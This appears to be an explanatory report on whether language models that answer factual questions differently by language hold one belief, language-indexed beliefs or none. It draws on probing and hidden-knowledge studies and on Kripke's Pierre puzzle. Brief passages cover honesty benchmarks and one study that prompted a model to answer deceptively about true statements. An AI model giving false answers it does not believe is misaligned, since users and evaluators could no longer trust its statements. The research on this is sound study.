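# When a language model's answer depends on the language: one belief, several beliefs, or none

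## The question and the ideas it needs

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Most such models work in many languages, but their answers to the same factual question can differ from one language to another. Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, asked models which country the artist Rashed Al Shashai comes from. Several answered correctly in Arabic (Saudi Arabia) but incorrectly in English, Hindi and Swahili. This gap has nearly disappeared in some newer models but not in others. Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026), in *NaijaFacts*, found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 kept nearly all their knowledge of British and American statistics when the questions moved from English into Nigerian languages, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 kept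 about a third.

A model's answers are language-divergent if they differ in content when only the language of the question changes. It is not obvious what a model that gives such answers believes, if anything. It may believe the right answer but not always be able to retrieve it. It may believe one thing in Arabic and another in English, or it may have no settled belief on the matter.

This report uses one invented example throughout. Someone asks two models, A and B, "What is the capital of Australia?" a hundred times in English and a hundred times in Swahili, in a new conversation each time. The capital is Canberra, though Sydney and Melbourne are bigger and more famous.

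| Answer | English, A and B alike | Swahili, model A | Swahili, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 95 | 30 | 51 |
| Sydney | 3 | 55 | 26 |
| Melbourne | 2 | 15 | 23 |

In English, the two models' answers are indistinguishable. In Swahili, A's most common answer is wrong. B still gives the right answer more often than any other, but only about half the time, and its errors are split almost evenly between the other two cities. With a hundred draws, the uncertainty is roughly ten points either way, so the difference between 30 and 51 is probably not just chance, though the difference between B's 26 and 23 could easily be.

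Several descriptions seem to fit these figures. Each model may store a single fact, that Canberra is the capital, which the Swahili question often fails to bring out (an access failure). Or the model may have language-indexed beliefs, which guide its answers in one language but not in another, so that A believes the capital is Canberra when it works in English and Sydney when it works in Swahili. This applies fragmentation to models. Fragmentation is the view, held by some philosophers about people, that a mind contains several separate bodies of belief, each active only in some circumstances. The model may instead be in a state of in-between belief, where it is not quite right either to say that it believes Canberra is the capital or to deny it. Or language models may have no beliefs at all, only tendencies to produce some words after others.

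There are also two more mundane explanations. The first is that the model never learned the fact. That is hard to believe about Canberra, given ninety-five correct answers in English, but it would be the natural first guess for an obscure fact with a weaker English score. The title of *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) refers to the difference between a fact the model lacks and one it has but can't retrieve. The second explanation is that the model misunderstood the question. The Swahili for "capital" is *mji mkuu*, literally something like "chief city". A model with a weak grasp of the phrase might take it to mean the biggest city, which is Sydney.

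### How a model produces an answer

Before a model processes a question, software splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for non-specialists, says that tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 50,000 to 200,000 entries. Text in languages other than English tends to split into more tokens, and the model has usually been trained on much less of it.

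The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers, from a dozen to more than a hundred. At every layer, the model draws in information from the surrounding text and adds the result to the list. The list at a given layer is called the token's hidden state. The weights are the numbers that determine how the model does these calculations. They are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers. Anything the model retains about Australia between conversations is stored in the weights.

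From the last layer's hidden state the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If z(i) is the score of token i, its probability is

p(i) = exp(z(i)/τ) / Σ exp(z(j)/τ),

where the sum runs over all tokens j and τ is a setting called the temperature. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through a toy case. After "The dog chased", the scores 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 for "cat", "ball" and "car" become, at a temperature of 1, probabilities of about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.10. The program draws one token at random with those odds, appends it to the text and starts again. This is why one question can get different answers on different occasions.

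Temperature can change these results substantially. Suppose the invented counts came from a temperature of 1 and match the underlying probabilities exactly, and that the first token determines the answer. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one. In Swahili, model A would now answer Sydney about 73 times in a hundred and Canberra 22 times, while model B would answer Canberra about 68 times. Near zero, A would always answer Sydney and B would always answer Canberra. An experimenter who took one answer per language at that setting would classify A as ignorant and B as fully informed, and would not see how the answers vary. Aggarwal and colleagues set the temperature to zero, a common choice for repeatability.

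A language model uses the same weights for every language, and no part of the network is designed for a particular one, so any separation or sharing between languages has to arise in training. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) cites findings that multilingual models keep a largely language-independent conceptual space in their middle layers. If that holds for the question about Australia, the English and Swahili versions should lead to similar hidden states in those layers, and any error in Swahili should arise in the layers before or after them.

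### Instruments for looking inside

Researchers test such ideas by examining or altering a model's insides, and three techniques recur in the experiments.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether an answer is correct, from a model's hidden states. Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, describe how researchers usually take high accuracy as evidence that the model has learned the property. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a probe finds correlations. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) treats the result as an upper bound on what the model could use; to show that the model does use the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes too.

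The logit lens takes the hidden state from a middle layer and converts it into word scores as though it came from the last layer. This shows how the score for "Canberra" rises or falls from layer to layer. But the model wasn't trained to have its middle layers read this way, and the scores can be badly off, especially in the early layers, as *The Latin Substrate* (2026) warns. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied different methods to the same hidden states to find out which language a model was working in internally. The plain logit lens gave English much more weight than a method that compares a hidden state with the clusters formed by text in each language. So a finding that a model "thinks in English" may depend a good deal on the method used.

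Knowledge editing changes the weights so that the model gives a new answer about one fact, ideally in every phrasing and without disturbing anything else. Editing a fact in English and then asking about it in Swahili can help test whether the model uses the same stored copy for both languages. However, an edited fact may not behave like one the model learned in the ordinary way. In *KnowledgeDebugger*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) edited GPT-2 XL, an old and small model, to say that Elon Musk was born in Germany. Before the edit, South Africa first appeared in the logit lens at layer 39; afterwards, "Germany" was the top prediction as early as layer 24. This is only one fact in one model, but it is a reason to be cautious about what an edit reveals.

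### Three theories of belief

None of these instruments detects belief itself, so interpreting their readings depends on what belief is, which philosophers have long disputed. They generally start from the idea that to believe something is to take it to be true, whether or not one is thinking about it at the time. What one believes is a proposition, and sentences in different languages can express the same one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss". The English and Swahili questions about Australia therefore concern a single proposition, which is why the different answers are puzzling.

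Representationalism is the view that to believe something is to have a stored inner representation of it that plays the right role. Probably most contemporary philosophers of mind accept some version. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with a robot that stores a sentence meaning "the chemical formula for water is H2O" and retrieves it when someone asks what water consists of. The stored representation must also be ready for use in reasoning and planning where it is relevant. If the robot retrieves its sentence for questions in English but usually fails to for questions in Swahili, the representationalist has to decide how ready a representation must be to count as a belief, which the theory's basic statement does not specify.

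According to dispositionalism, to believe that Canberra is the capital is to be disposed to act, reason and react as though it were. This includes assenting when someone asserts it, showing surprise at evidence against it, and relying on it in making plans. Inner workings matter only so far as they sustain these dispositions. Traditional versions count the disposition to assent only under suitable conditions, one of which is that the believer understands the language. That condition could be a reason to discount the answer "Sydney" from a model whose Swahili is poor, but hardly from one that handles Swahili well. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, note that the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes dispositions to conscious experience in the pattern, and counts a being with only part of the pattern as a borderline believer.

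According to interpretationism, a system believes whatever best makes sense of its behaviour. Daniel Dennett, who with Donald Davidson is the view's best-known defender, held that a system has beliefs if an observer can predict it well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, turned this idea into a test. They gave each model 16 differently framed requests about the same uncertain matter, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They then checked whether a single number, read as the model's degree of belief, could be used to predict its responses to requests held back from the analysis. For highly capable models, using that number ranked the held-back responses correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons; weaker models did much worse. The study varied how a decision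 was framed, so it doesn't show whether one number could also predict a model's answers in both English and Swahili. For model A, that looks doubtful. Dennett and Davidson also accepted that two incompatible interpretations can fit equally well, in which case there may be no fact about which is right. The interpretation that a model has one belief and bad Swahili and the interpretation that it has two beliefs might be such a pair.

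An account of belief can combine requirements from more than one theory. *Truthful AI* (2021) proposes that a good way of ascribing beliefs to an AI system should predict what the system does where it acts competently, and should also correspond naturally to the computations that cause its behaviour. The competence condition affects how much weight the Swahili answers get. If the model is not competent in Swahili, those answers are weak evidence about its beliefs, and we can still rely on the English ones. But if it is fluent, any ascription of beliefs has to account for the 55 answers of "Sydney".

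### Knowledge, truthfulness and honesty

Researchers who test language models often write that a model "knows" a fact when they mean that it answers correctly, or could be made to. Philosophers usually mean more than this. They traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, and although few now accept that definition as it stands, most still treat knowledge as a kind of belief. Model A might believe, in Swahili, that Sydney is the capital of Australia, but it cannot know this in any language because the claim is false. If language models have no beliefs, then on this view they also have no knowledge, however many questions they answer correctly.

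A related distinction separates truthfulness, which is saying what is true, from honesty, which is saying what one believes. *Truthful AI* states both as rules about every statement S, and adds a third property for completeness:

- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

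An honest and undeluded system must be truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. A false statement therefore always shows a failure of honesty or a false belief. When model A answers "Sydney" in Swahili, it is untruthful whatever it believes. Which other property has failed depends on how we describe A's beliefs. If A believes only that Canberra is the capital, whichever language it is using, the answer breaks the honesty rule. If A has a separate Swahili belief that Sydney is the capital, the answer is honest and A is deluded. If A has no beliefs, every statement it makes breaks the honesty rule, even the true ones, which is an odd result.

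These rules leave out intention, which most definitions of lying require. They also assume that someone can find out what the system believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) puts this assumption into practice by eliciting a belief with one prompt and a statement with another. It scores honesty by comparing the statement with the belief, and accuracy by comparing the belief with the truth. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls honesty "operationally undefined" where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Answers that differ between languages raise another difficulty for a method like MASK's, because the belief it elicits may depend on the language of the prompt.

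### What hangs on the answer

How a developer should repair the model depends on which description is right. If the model stores the fact once but fails to retrieve it when asked in Swahili, adding Swahili sentences about Canberra to the training text addresses only that fact and leaves the underlying fault in place. Improving how the model retrieves stored facts from Swahili questions could correct thousands of answers at once. If the model keeps a separate Swahili belief, a correction made in English may leave it unchanged, and the developer would then have to find and change it too. If the model never learned the fact, the developer needs to add new data, whereas a misunderstood question means that the model's Swahili needs to improve.

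It also affects what an evaluation in English shows. Models A and B have identical English scores. On the one-belief view, those scores are still evidence of what each model as a whole has stored, and a second test can measure how well the model retrieves it in other languages. On the view that a model has separate beliefs in each language, the scores describe only what each model believes in English. The same doubt applies when evaluators check a model for false or harmful beliefs in English and developers then release it in fifty languages.

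A Swahili speaker who gets "Sydney" from model A has no sign that the answer depends on the language of the question. *Same question, different history* (2026) found the same problem when it examined how models credit inventions that more than one nation claims. The credit shifted with the language of the question, and nothing in the answer indicated this to the user. The Swahili speaker is misinformed whichever description of the model is correct, because the answer is false. Saying that the model misled them is a more serious charge, and it is hard to make sense of unless the model had the right answer and gave a different one.

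## The view that the model holds one belief it cannot always reach

On this view, model A believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and still believes this when it answers "Sydney" in Swahili. The belief is stored in the weights whatever the language of the question, but some questions elicit it better than others.

### Storage and retrieval

The best support for the view comes from human memory. Someone can fail to recall an actor's name all through dinner and then remember it on the way home. It would be odd to say that she stopped believing the actor had that name and then started again, since she learned nothing in between. If a friend had offered her three names, she would probably have picked the right one at once. People can fail to retrieve a fact that they still have stored. The same goes for people who speak two languages. An Australian who freezes when her Swahili teacher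 asks her to name her country's capital has not changed her mind about which city it is.

Model A differs from the woman at dinner in that she knows the name is missing, whereas A gives a wrong answer more often than the right one. But under time pressure, many people would also say "Sydney" and then realize their mistake. A defender of the one-belief view can say that Sydney is strongly associated with Australia, and that this association determines the answer when the Swahili question retrieves the stored fact only weakly. Representationalism is compatible with this explanation, but it leaves open how hard to reach a stored fact can become before the belief is gone. Schwitzgebel raises this difficulty with the case of someone who slowly forgets a name.

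Language models show a similar split between storage and retrieval. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* counts a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage it comes from, cut off just before the fact. It counts a fact as known only if the model can also answer four separate questions about it, two in each direction (where did Oasis play their first gig, and which band played its first gig there). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but, without reasoning first, did not know between a quarter and a third of them.

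Part of that gap comes from the definitions, since a fact counts as encoded after one success but as not known after one failure. Two other results are better evidence. When reasoning models could reason before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had encoded but did not know, and at most 20 per cent of those they had not encoded. Nearly all the models also did worse on questions asked in the reverse direction, but not when the right answer was one of four options, so they could recognise answers they could not recall.

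### A measure of hidden knowledge

These tests look only at behaviour. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, proposed a way to compare what a model's outputs show with what its hidden states contain. They take a question, a set of correct answers (different wordings count separately), a set of plausible wrong answers, and a method that gives every answer a score. They then pair each correct answer with each wrong one:

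K(q) = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K for a fact is the average of K(q) over all paraphrases of the question. If K is 1, the model knows the fact perfectly by that scoring method.

A scoring method is external if it uses only the probabilities of the model's output tokens. The study used three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when someone presents it and asks. An internal method may use hidden states as well, and here it was a probe. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if

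average internal K > highest average external K + Δ,

where Δ is a margin that rules out chance differences. The definition covers every possible external method, and no study can try them all. So a positive result always leaves open that a better prompt would have brought the knowledge out, which is how *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* interprets such findings.

One of the study's questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. It is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. These are the scores from Gemma 2 9B, leaving out the length-adjusted method:

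| Candidate answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of calling it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

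Two correct answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs, and the probe scores the correct answer higher in all eight. But K depends only on the order of the scores. The probe's output is its estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, and even its highest-scoring answer, "Volvo Buses", gets less than 50%. A model can therefore have perfect knowledge in this sense even when the probe detects nothing inside it that marks any answer as true. Such knowledge falls some way short of belief as philosophers usually understand it.

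### What the study found

Gekhman and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Each model answered about 1,700 questions asking who married someone, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one by hand if it was not among them.

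The probe beat every external method for all three models and all four kinds of question. On average, the internal K was 40 per cent higher than the best external K (for example, 0.7 compared with 0.5). The gap was 57 per cent for Gemma but only 14 per cent for Llama, which was relatively good at judging answers when asked. For 9 per cent of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

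The study asked every question in English, with only one phrasing, so it didn't directly test whether answers change with the language. It also left out capital cities, because there are only about 200 of them and a model could guess. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) compares languages and identifies facts that models can give in English but not in the language of the original question. However, it examines only the models' answers, so it cannot show whether a model still held the fact internally when it answered wrongly.

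Later evidence for hidden knowledge in English is mixed. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained probes to pick the right option from the hidden states of two models of similar size. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate than the models' own answers. On most tests of ordinary knowledge, the difference was close to zero. This may be because hidden knowledge is mainly a problem of recall, and a multiple-choice question shows the right answer, so the model only has to recognise it.

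Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most of the knowledge missing from a model's answers can still be found in its output scores. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the model answered "yes" every time. But the size of the lead "yes" had over "no" ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent for a probe. Moving the cut-off between "yes" and "no" raised the model's accuracy from 50 to 81 per cent. In a model of 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the output scores fell below one percentage point.

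This is a good reason to distrust any study that compares a probe only with a model's plain answers. It is a weaker objection to Gekhman and colleagues' study, which compared the probe with output probabilities. K also has no cut-off that could be set wrongly, since it depends only on the order of the scores, and adding the same amount to every score leaves that order unchanged.

### Scoring the invented models

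Suppose that the counts for models A and B are their output probabilities, and that the three cities are the only candidates. Pairing the correct answer with each of the two wrong ones gives two pairs. In English, Canberra is more probable than either of the other cities, so the external K is 1. In Swahili, model A gives Canberra (30) a higher probability than Melbourne (15) but a lower one than Sydney (55), so the external K is 0.5. If a probe on A's hidden states ranked Canberra first in Swahili, the internal K would be 1. We would expect this result if the one-belief view were correct, but meeting the definition of hidden knowledge would require many such questions and a comparison with the other external methods.

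In Swahili, model B ranks Canberra (51) above both Sydney (26) and Melbourne (23), so its external K is already 1 and a probe cannot raise it. Yet B still gives a wrong answer about half the time. K measures only whether the right answer comes first, not by how much, so a model can have trouble producing a fact without having any hidden knowledge of it.

A more serious difficulty is that K for a fact is an average over paraphrases, so it depends on whether translations count as paraphrases. The English and Swahili questions express the same proposition, which is a reason to count them as paraphrases. Model A's external K is then (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, and its internal K is 1 if the probe succeeds in both languages. On this count, the model has one piece of knowledge and expresses it imperfectly. If each language instead has its own set of paraphrases, A has complete knowledge in English, with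 nothing hidden, and a large gap between internal and external knowledge in Swahili.

The counts are the same either way. Averaging them assumes that both questions measure a single body of knowledge. This is the claim in dispute between the one-belief view and its rivals, so the average of 0.75 can't be evidence for the one-belief view. The average is also somewhat arbitrary, because it would rise to 0.98 with twenty English phrasings and one Swahili phrasing.

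Averaging across phrasings seems harmless within English. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* compared two styles of phrasing in 104 statistical tests and found no significant difference in any. Translation can make a much bigger difference, as it does for model A, so it is safer to report K separately for each language and leave open how many beliefs the model has.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

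Suppose that a probe does rank Canberra first in Swahili. Researchers trained the probe on answers they had labelled right or wrong, so a sceptic may suspect that the knowledge is in the probe rather than the model. The crudest form of this suspicion is easy to answer, because Gekhman and colleagues removed overlapping facts from the training questions, and a simple classifier trained on other products cannot learn from them who makes the Volvo B58.

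The probe could still have learned what right answers tend to look like. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the hidden states did. The same thing could have happened in the *Inside-Out* study. Its correct training answers all matched a database entry exactly, while the wrong ones were random samples at a high temperature. And in the 9 per cent of cases where the model never produced the right answer, the researchers had added it from the database to a list of the model's own attempts. A probe that had partly learned to spot tidy database entries would do well in those cases. This might explain some of the 9 per cent, but it does little to explain the B58 case, where "BMW" and "BMW Group" are as tidy as "Volvo".

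A probe may also pick up how hard a question is for models in general. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, tried to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own hidden states or those of a different model. The other model's states usually worked about as well. But in factual tasks the models were both right or both wrong on about 80 per cent of questions, which could hide a difference. On the factual questions that only one model got right, a model's own states had an advantage of about 5 per cent. They had no advantage on mathematical questions. So a probe can detect something about a model's own store of facts, but the effect is modest.

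Even if the information is the model's own, the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that hidden states can contain "leftover" information from earlier processing that later layers never access. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, looked for such unused information in Gemma 2 9B, the model with the largest gap in the *Inside-Out* study. They told the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true, and used a sparse autoencoder to split its hidden states into thousands of simpler features. Only about 12 per cent of the features that mattered most to a truth probe were also among those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing these shared features changed 13 to 27 per cent of answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed 6 per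 cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent.

One reply is that a model can be made to act on such information. Park and colleagues altered hidden states so that the part that predicts the model's choice agreed with the part that predicts the correct option, and accuracy went up. This shows that the information is usable, though not that the model was using it before. On the one-belief view, model A doesn't use its stored fact when it answers "Sydney" because retrieval fails, and the same fact produces the answer when retrieval works. To support this view, researchers would have to show that what the probe reads in Swahili is also what makes the model say "Canberra" in English.

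The probe might also fail. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates two kinds of false answer. Some have little to do with what the model has learned about the subject. Others come from a strong but misleading association, as when a model says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, where he lived for years. In Llama 3 8B, methods for detecting errors ranked correct answers above errors of the first kind in 86 to 93 per cent of comparisons. For errors of association the figure was 48 to 69 per cent, and guessing would give 50. These errors are harder to detect because they look much like correct recall inside the model. "Sydney" is an error of association, so a probe might rank it above "Canberra" even if A has the right answer stored. A failed probe would therefore not refute the one-belief view.

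### Can a belief lie idle?

Another objection is that the information is there and belongs to the model, but is not a belief. If a model fails to give an answer in 1,000 attempts, it is hard to see how it could be disposed to speak, reason or act as though that answer were true. A dispositionalist will therefore say that it has no such belief. A representationalist should also hesitate, because a stored representation has to play the right role to count as a belief, and being readable by someone else's classifier does little to meet that requirement.

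But a model that fails to generate an answer in one setting may still be able to use it in another. In the *Inside-Out* study, asking the model whether a given answer was correct always measured more knowledge than the other external methods did. So models can often endorse answers that they would be unlikely to produce. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) uses a smaller hint, giving the model only the first token of the right answer to see whether it can finish it, with the first tokens of wrong answers as a control.

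Reasoning can help as well. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, took models whose reasoning can be switched on or off and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. With reasoning on, the models found more correct answers, in some cases nearly twice as many, although most of the questions needed no working out. Only some of the benefit came from recalling related facts first. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions was 26.2 per cent, compared with 20.6 per cent with no reasoning. These words contain no information about the answer, so the model must already have had the answer or what it needed to reach it.

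This reply works for facts that show up in the model's behavior under some reasonable conditions. If a probe can find a fact that never affects anything the model does, it seems better to say that the model contains the information than to say that the model believes it.

Model A does use its knowledge of Canberra, which guides 95 answers in a hundred in English and perhaps the 30 correct ones in Swahili. It is harder to say why we should call this one belief that often fails in Swahili, rather than an English belief with a weaker Swahili counterpart. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) proposes a standard that could help, taken from the philosopher Martin Davies's account of tacit knowledge. Roughly, a system has a single piece of tacit knowledge if a single internal state is part of the causal explanation of all the performances that the knowledge is supposed to explain. By this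 standard, A has one belief about the capital if the same stored state lies behind "Canberra" in both languages. Changing that state should then change the answers in both. If the answers depend on two separate states, the one-belief view is wrong about A, even if a probe ranks Canberra first in both languages.

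## The view that the model holds a separate belief for each language

If different internal states produce model A's answers in English and Swahili, we could say that A has two beliefs about Australia's capital, one for each language. But this may imply that A contradicts itself. Philosophers have argued for decades about a similar case, in which a man seems to contradict himself by believing one thing in French and another in English.

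### Pierre and London

In *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a Frenchman, Pierre, who speaks only French. Pierre has heard of a beautiful city called Londres, and says "Londres est jolie" (London is pretty). Later he moves to an ugly part of London and picks up English from his neighbours, without translating between the two languages. He calls his new city "London" and says in English that London is not pretty. He doesn't realise that London is Londres, so he goes on saying in French that Londres is pretty.

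Does Pierre believe that London is pretty? Kripke showed that our usual ways of reporting beliefs lead to contradictory answers. They rely on three principles, all of which are hard to deny:

- Disquotation: a normal English speaker who sincerely assents to "London is pretty", after reflection, believes that London is pretty. The same goes for other sentences, and for French speakers and French sentences.
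- Strengthened disquotation: a normal speaker who is not reticent is disposed to assent to a sentence if and only if he believes what it expresses. Someone with no such disposition therefore lacks the belief.
- Translation: if a sentence is true in one language, its translation into any other language is true as well.

Sider, in *Kripke's Puzzle about Belief*, a handout for students, condenses the argument into a few lines. With the intermediate steps put back, it goes like this:

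1. Pierre sincerely assents, after reflection, to "Londres est jolie".
2. By disquotation in French, "Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true.
3. By translation, Pierre believes that London is pretty.
4. Pierre is not reticent, and he has no disposition to assent to "London is pretty".
5. By strengthened disquotation in English, Pierre does not believe that London is pretty.

Steps 3 and 5 contradict each other, and the contradiction is ours rather than Pierre's. If we use only the simple form of disquotation, we get the milder result that Pierre believes London is pretty and also believes it is not. But that seems unfair to him, since he could be a brilliant logician and still be unable to discover his mistake by reasoning, because he doesn't know that the two names refer to one city.

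We could try to discount one of his statements. If we discount the French one, we have to say that Pierre changed his mind after he moved, although he stands by everything he ever said in French. If we discount the English one, we have to explain why he doesn't share his neighbours' belief that London is not pretty, even though he knows and says the same things about the city. Kripke adds that if an electric shock wiped out Pierre's French past, he would be exactly like his neighbours and would clearly share their belief. A shock that only destroys memories can't give anyone a new belief, so he must have had it already. *Kripke's Principle of Disquotation and the Epistemology of Belief Ascription* argues that we should discount both statements because we have no principled justification for ascribing either belief. Kripke offered no solution.

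### Where a model differs from Pierre

The same reasoning applies to model A. Disquotation and translation together imply that A believes the capital is Canberra and also believes it is Sydney. Someone who thinks A has language-indexed beliefs can accept both conclusions.

However, Pierre's excuse does not apply to A. Lewis (1981), in *What Puzzling Pierre Does Not Believe*, explained that Pierre is not inconsistent, because everything he believes could have been true together. Suppose that the English had beautified Bristol and renamed it Londer, that the French called it Londres, and that the real London had decayed into slums. If someone persuaded Pierre that all this was so, he would not have to give up any of his beliefs.

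A similar explanation would work for A only if it took the Swahili question to be about a different country, or about something other than being a capital. But the Swahili name for Australia is "Australia". Suppose also that A correctly translates *mji mkuu* as "capital" whenever someone asks. Then no possible state of the world would make both of its answers true, assuming a country has only one capital.

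Kripke thought that ordinary words were less troublesome than names. Someone who learned "doctor" and "médecin" separately would realise, if he reflected enough, that they apply to the same people. If someone agrees that Jones is a doctor but not that Jones is a physician, he has misunderstood a word or hasn't thought about what he is saying. Disquotation then doesn't apply, because it requires assent after reflection. "Capital" and *mji mkuu* seem more like "doctor" and "médecin" than like "London" and "Londres". So a critic can say that A's answer of "Sydney" is not reflective assent and so is no evidence of a belief.

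Whether the critic is right depends on what A does when it is given a chance to reconsider. If A translates the question into English, answers "Canberra" and then corrects its Swahili answer, "Sydney" looks like a slip. If A can translate every word of the question and still answers "Sydney", its case is odder than Pierre's, because it has the information that would expose the conflict but doesn't use it.

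### Bodies of belief that do not meet

People get into that position too. In *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), Lewis recalled that he used to believe that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Unlike Pierre, he was not confused about which street or railway he was thinking of. He explained the inconsistency by saying that his beliefs were fragmented and did not all come into play together. He wrote that the whole body of belief "appears now as one consistent corpus, now as another".

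This view fits Robert Stalnaker's definition of belief in *Inquiry* (1984), as quoted in Elga and Rayo's *Fragmentation and information access* (2019). By this definition, an agent believes something if at least one of the agent's belief states entails it. Stalnaker also allowed that a person's dispositions at one time may come from several belief states. Model A can therefore believe that Canberra is the only capital and also believe that Sydney is the only capital, without believing the two claims together, because no single belief state entails the combination.

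Andy Egan's *Seeing and Believing* (2008) argues that fragmentation can be useful, because beliefs formed in an unreliable way do less damage if they are kept apart from a person's other beliefs. His later chapter *Fragmented Models of Belief* repeats the argument and adds that fragmentation can even be the more rational state for someone who forms some beliefs unreliably. Something similar could be true of a language model. If it had learned many falsehoods from a small, unreliable collection of Swahili text, a barrier between languages would keep them out of its English answers. But the barrier would also keep what the model had learned in English out of its Swahili answers.

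Egan's argument against saying that Lewis had a single, inconsistent body of beliefs also applies to model A. Egan argues that Lewis would not have behaved like someone who thought Princeton was geometrically impossible. In Egan's telling, Lewis would point confidently along the tracks if asked on the train which way was north, and confidently across the street if asked on Nassau Street. He had two patterns of behaviour, and each made sense on its own. Similarly, A doesn't answer that Australia has two capitals or that the question makes no sense.

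Philosophers have compared belief to a map by which people steer. Egan adopts Seth Yalcin's suggestion to think of an atlas instead, with different pages in use at different times. To predict what someone will do, we need to know what is on each page and when that page is in use.

### An access table for model A

Elga and Rayo developed a way to record this. They start from the old telephone directory, which listed subscribers by name, and the reverse directory, which listed them by number and which computer hackers prized in the early 1980s. Both books contained the same information, but only the reverse directory let a hacker quickly find out who had a given number. Memory can work the same way. Elga and Rayo's character Jack has a neighbour, Beatrice Ogden, in apartment 23-H. He can't remember who lives in 23-H when someone asks him, but if someone asks how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he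 immediately says that she lives there.

An access table has a row for each elicitation condition, which is a situation in which the agent has to choose what to do or say. The row lists the information that is immediately available to the agent in that situation. Given what the agent wants, the table can then be used to predict how the agent will act. This is a simplified table for model A, filled in as the separate-belief view would have it:

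| Elicitation condition | Information available | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the capital in English | Canberra is the capital | 95 answers in 100 |
| Naming the capital in Swahili | Sydney is the capital | 55 answers in 100 |
| Translating "Canberra" and "capital" into Swahili | "Canberra" names the same city in both languages, and "capital" is *mji mkuu* | Supposed |
| Judging "Canberra is the capital" in English | The statement is true | Supposed |
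| Judging "Canberra is the capital" in Swahili | The statement is false | Supposed |

The translation row contains the information A would need to give its English answer in Swahili. According to the fragmentation view, A can have this information available for translating but not for answering. Egan gives an everyday example. When a friend's television went off in a power cut during a thunderstorm, the friend went upstairs to check email on the computer. The friend knew that computers need electricity, but didn't use that knowledge in deciding what to do.

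The entry for naming the capital in Swahili is open to dispute, because the counts behind it fit two different descriptions of A. In Jack's table, the row for naming the person in 23-H shows only that he has no relevant information. Elga and Rayo contrast Jack with a witness to a crime, who picks thin, bearded men out of police line-ups but helps a police artist to draw a fat man with no beard. Both rows of the witness's table contain information, and they conflict. If A has nothing to go on in Swahili and "Sydney" is a guess, then A is like Jack, its Swahili row should be blank, and the failure is one of access. If "Sydney is the capital" does guide A in Swahili, then A is like the witness and has a language-indexed belief.

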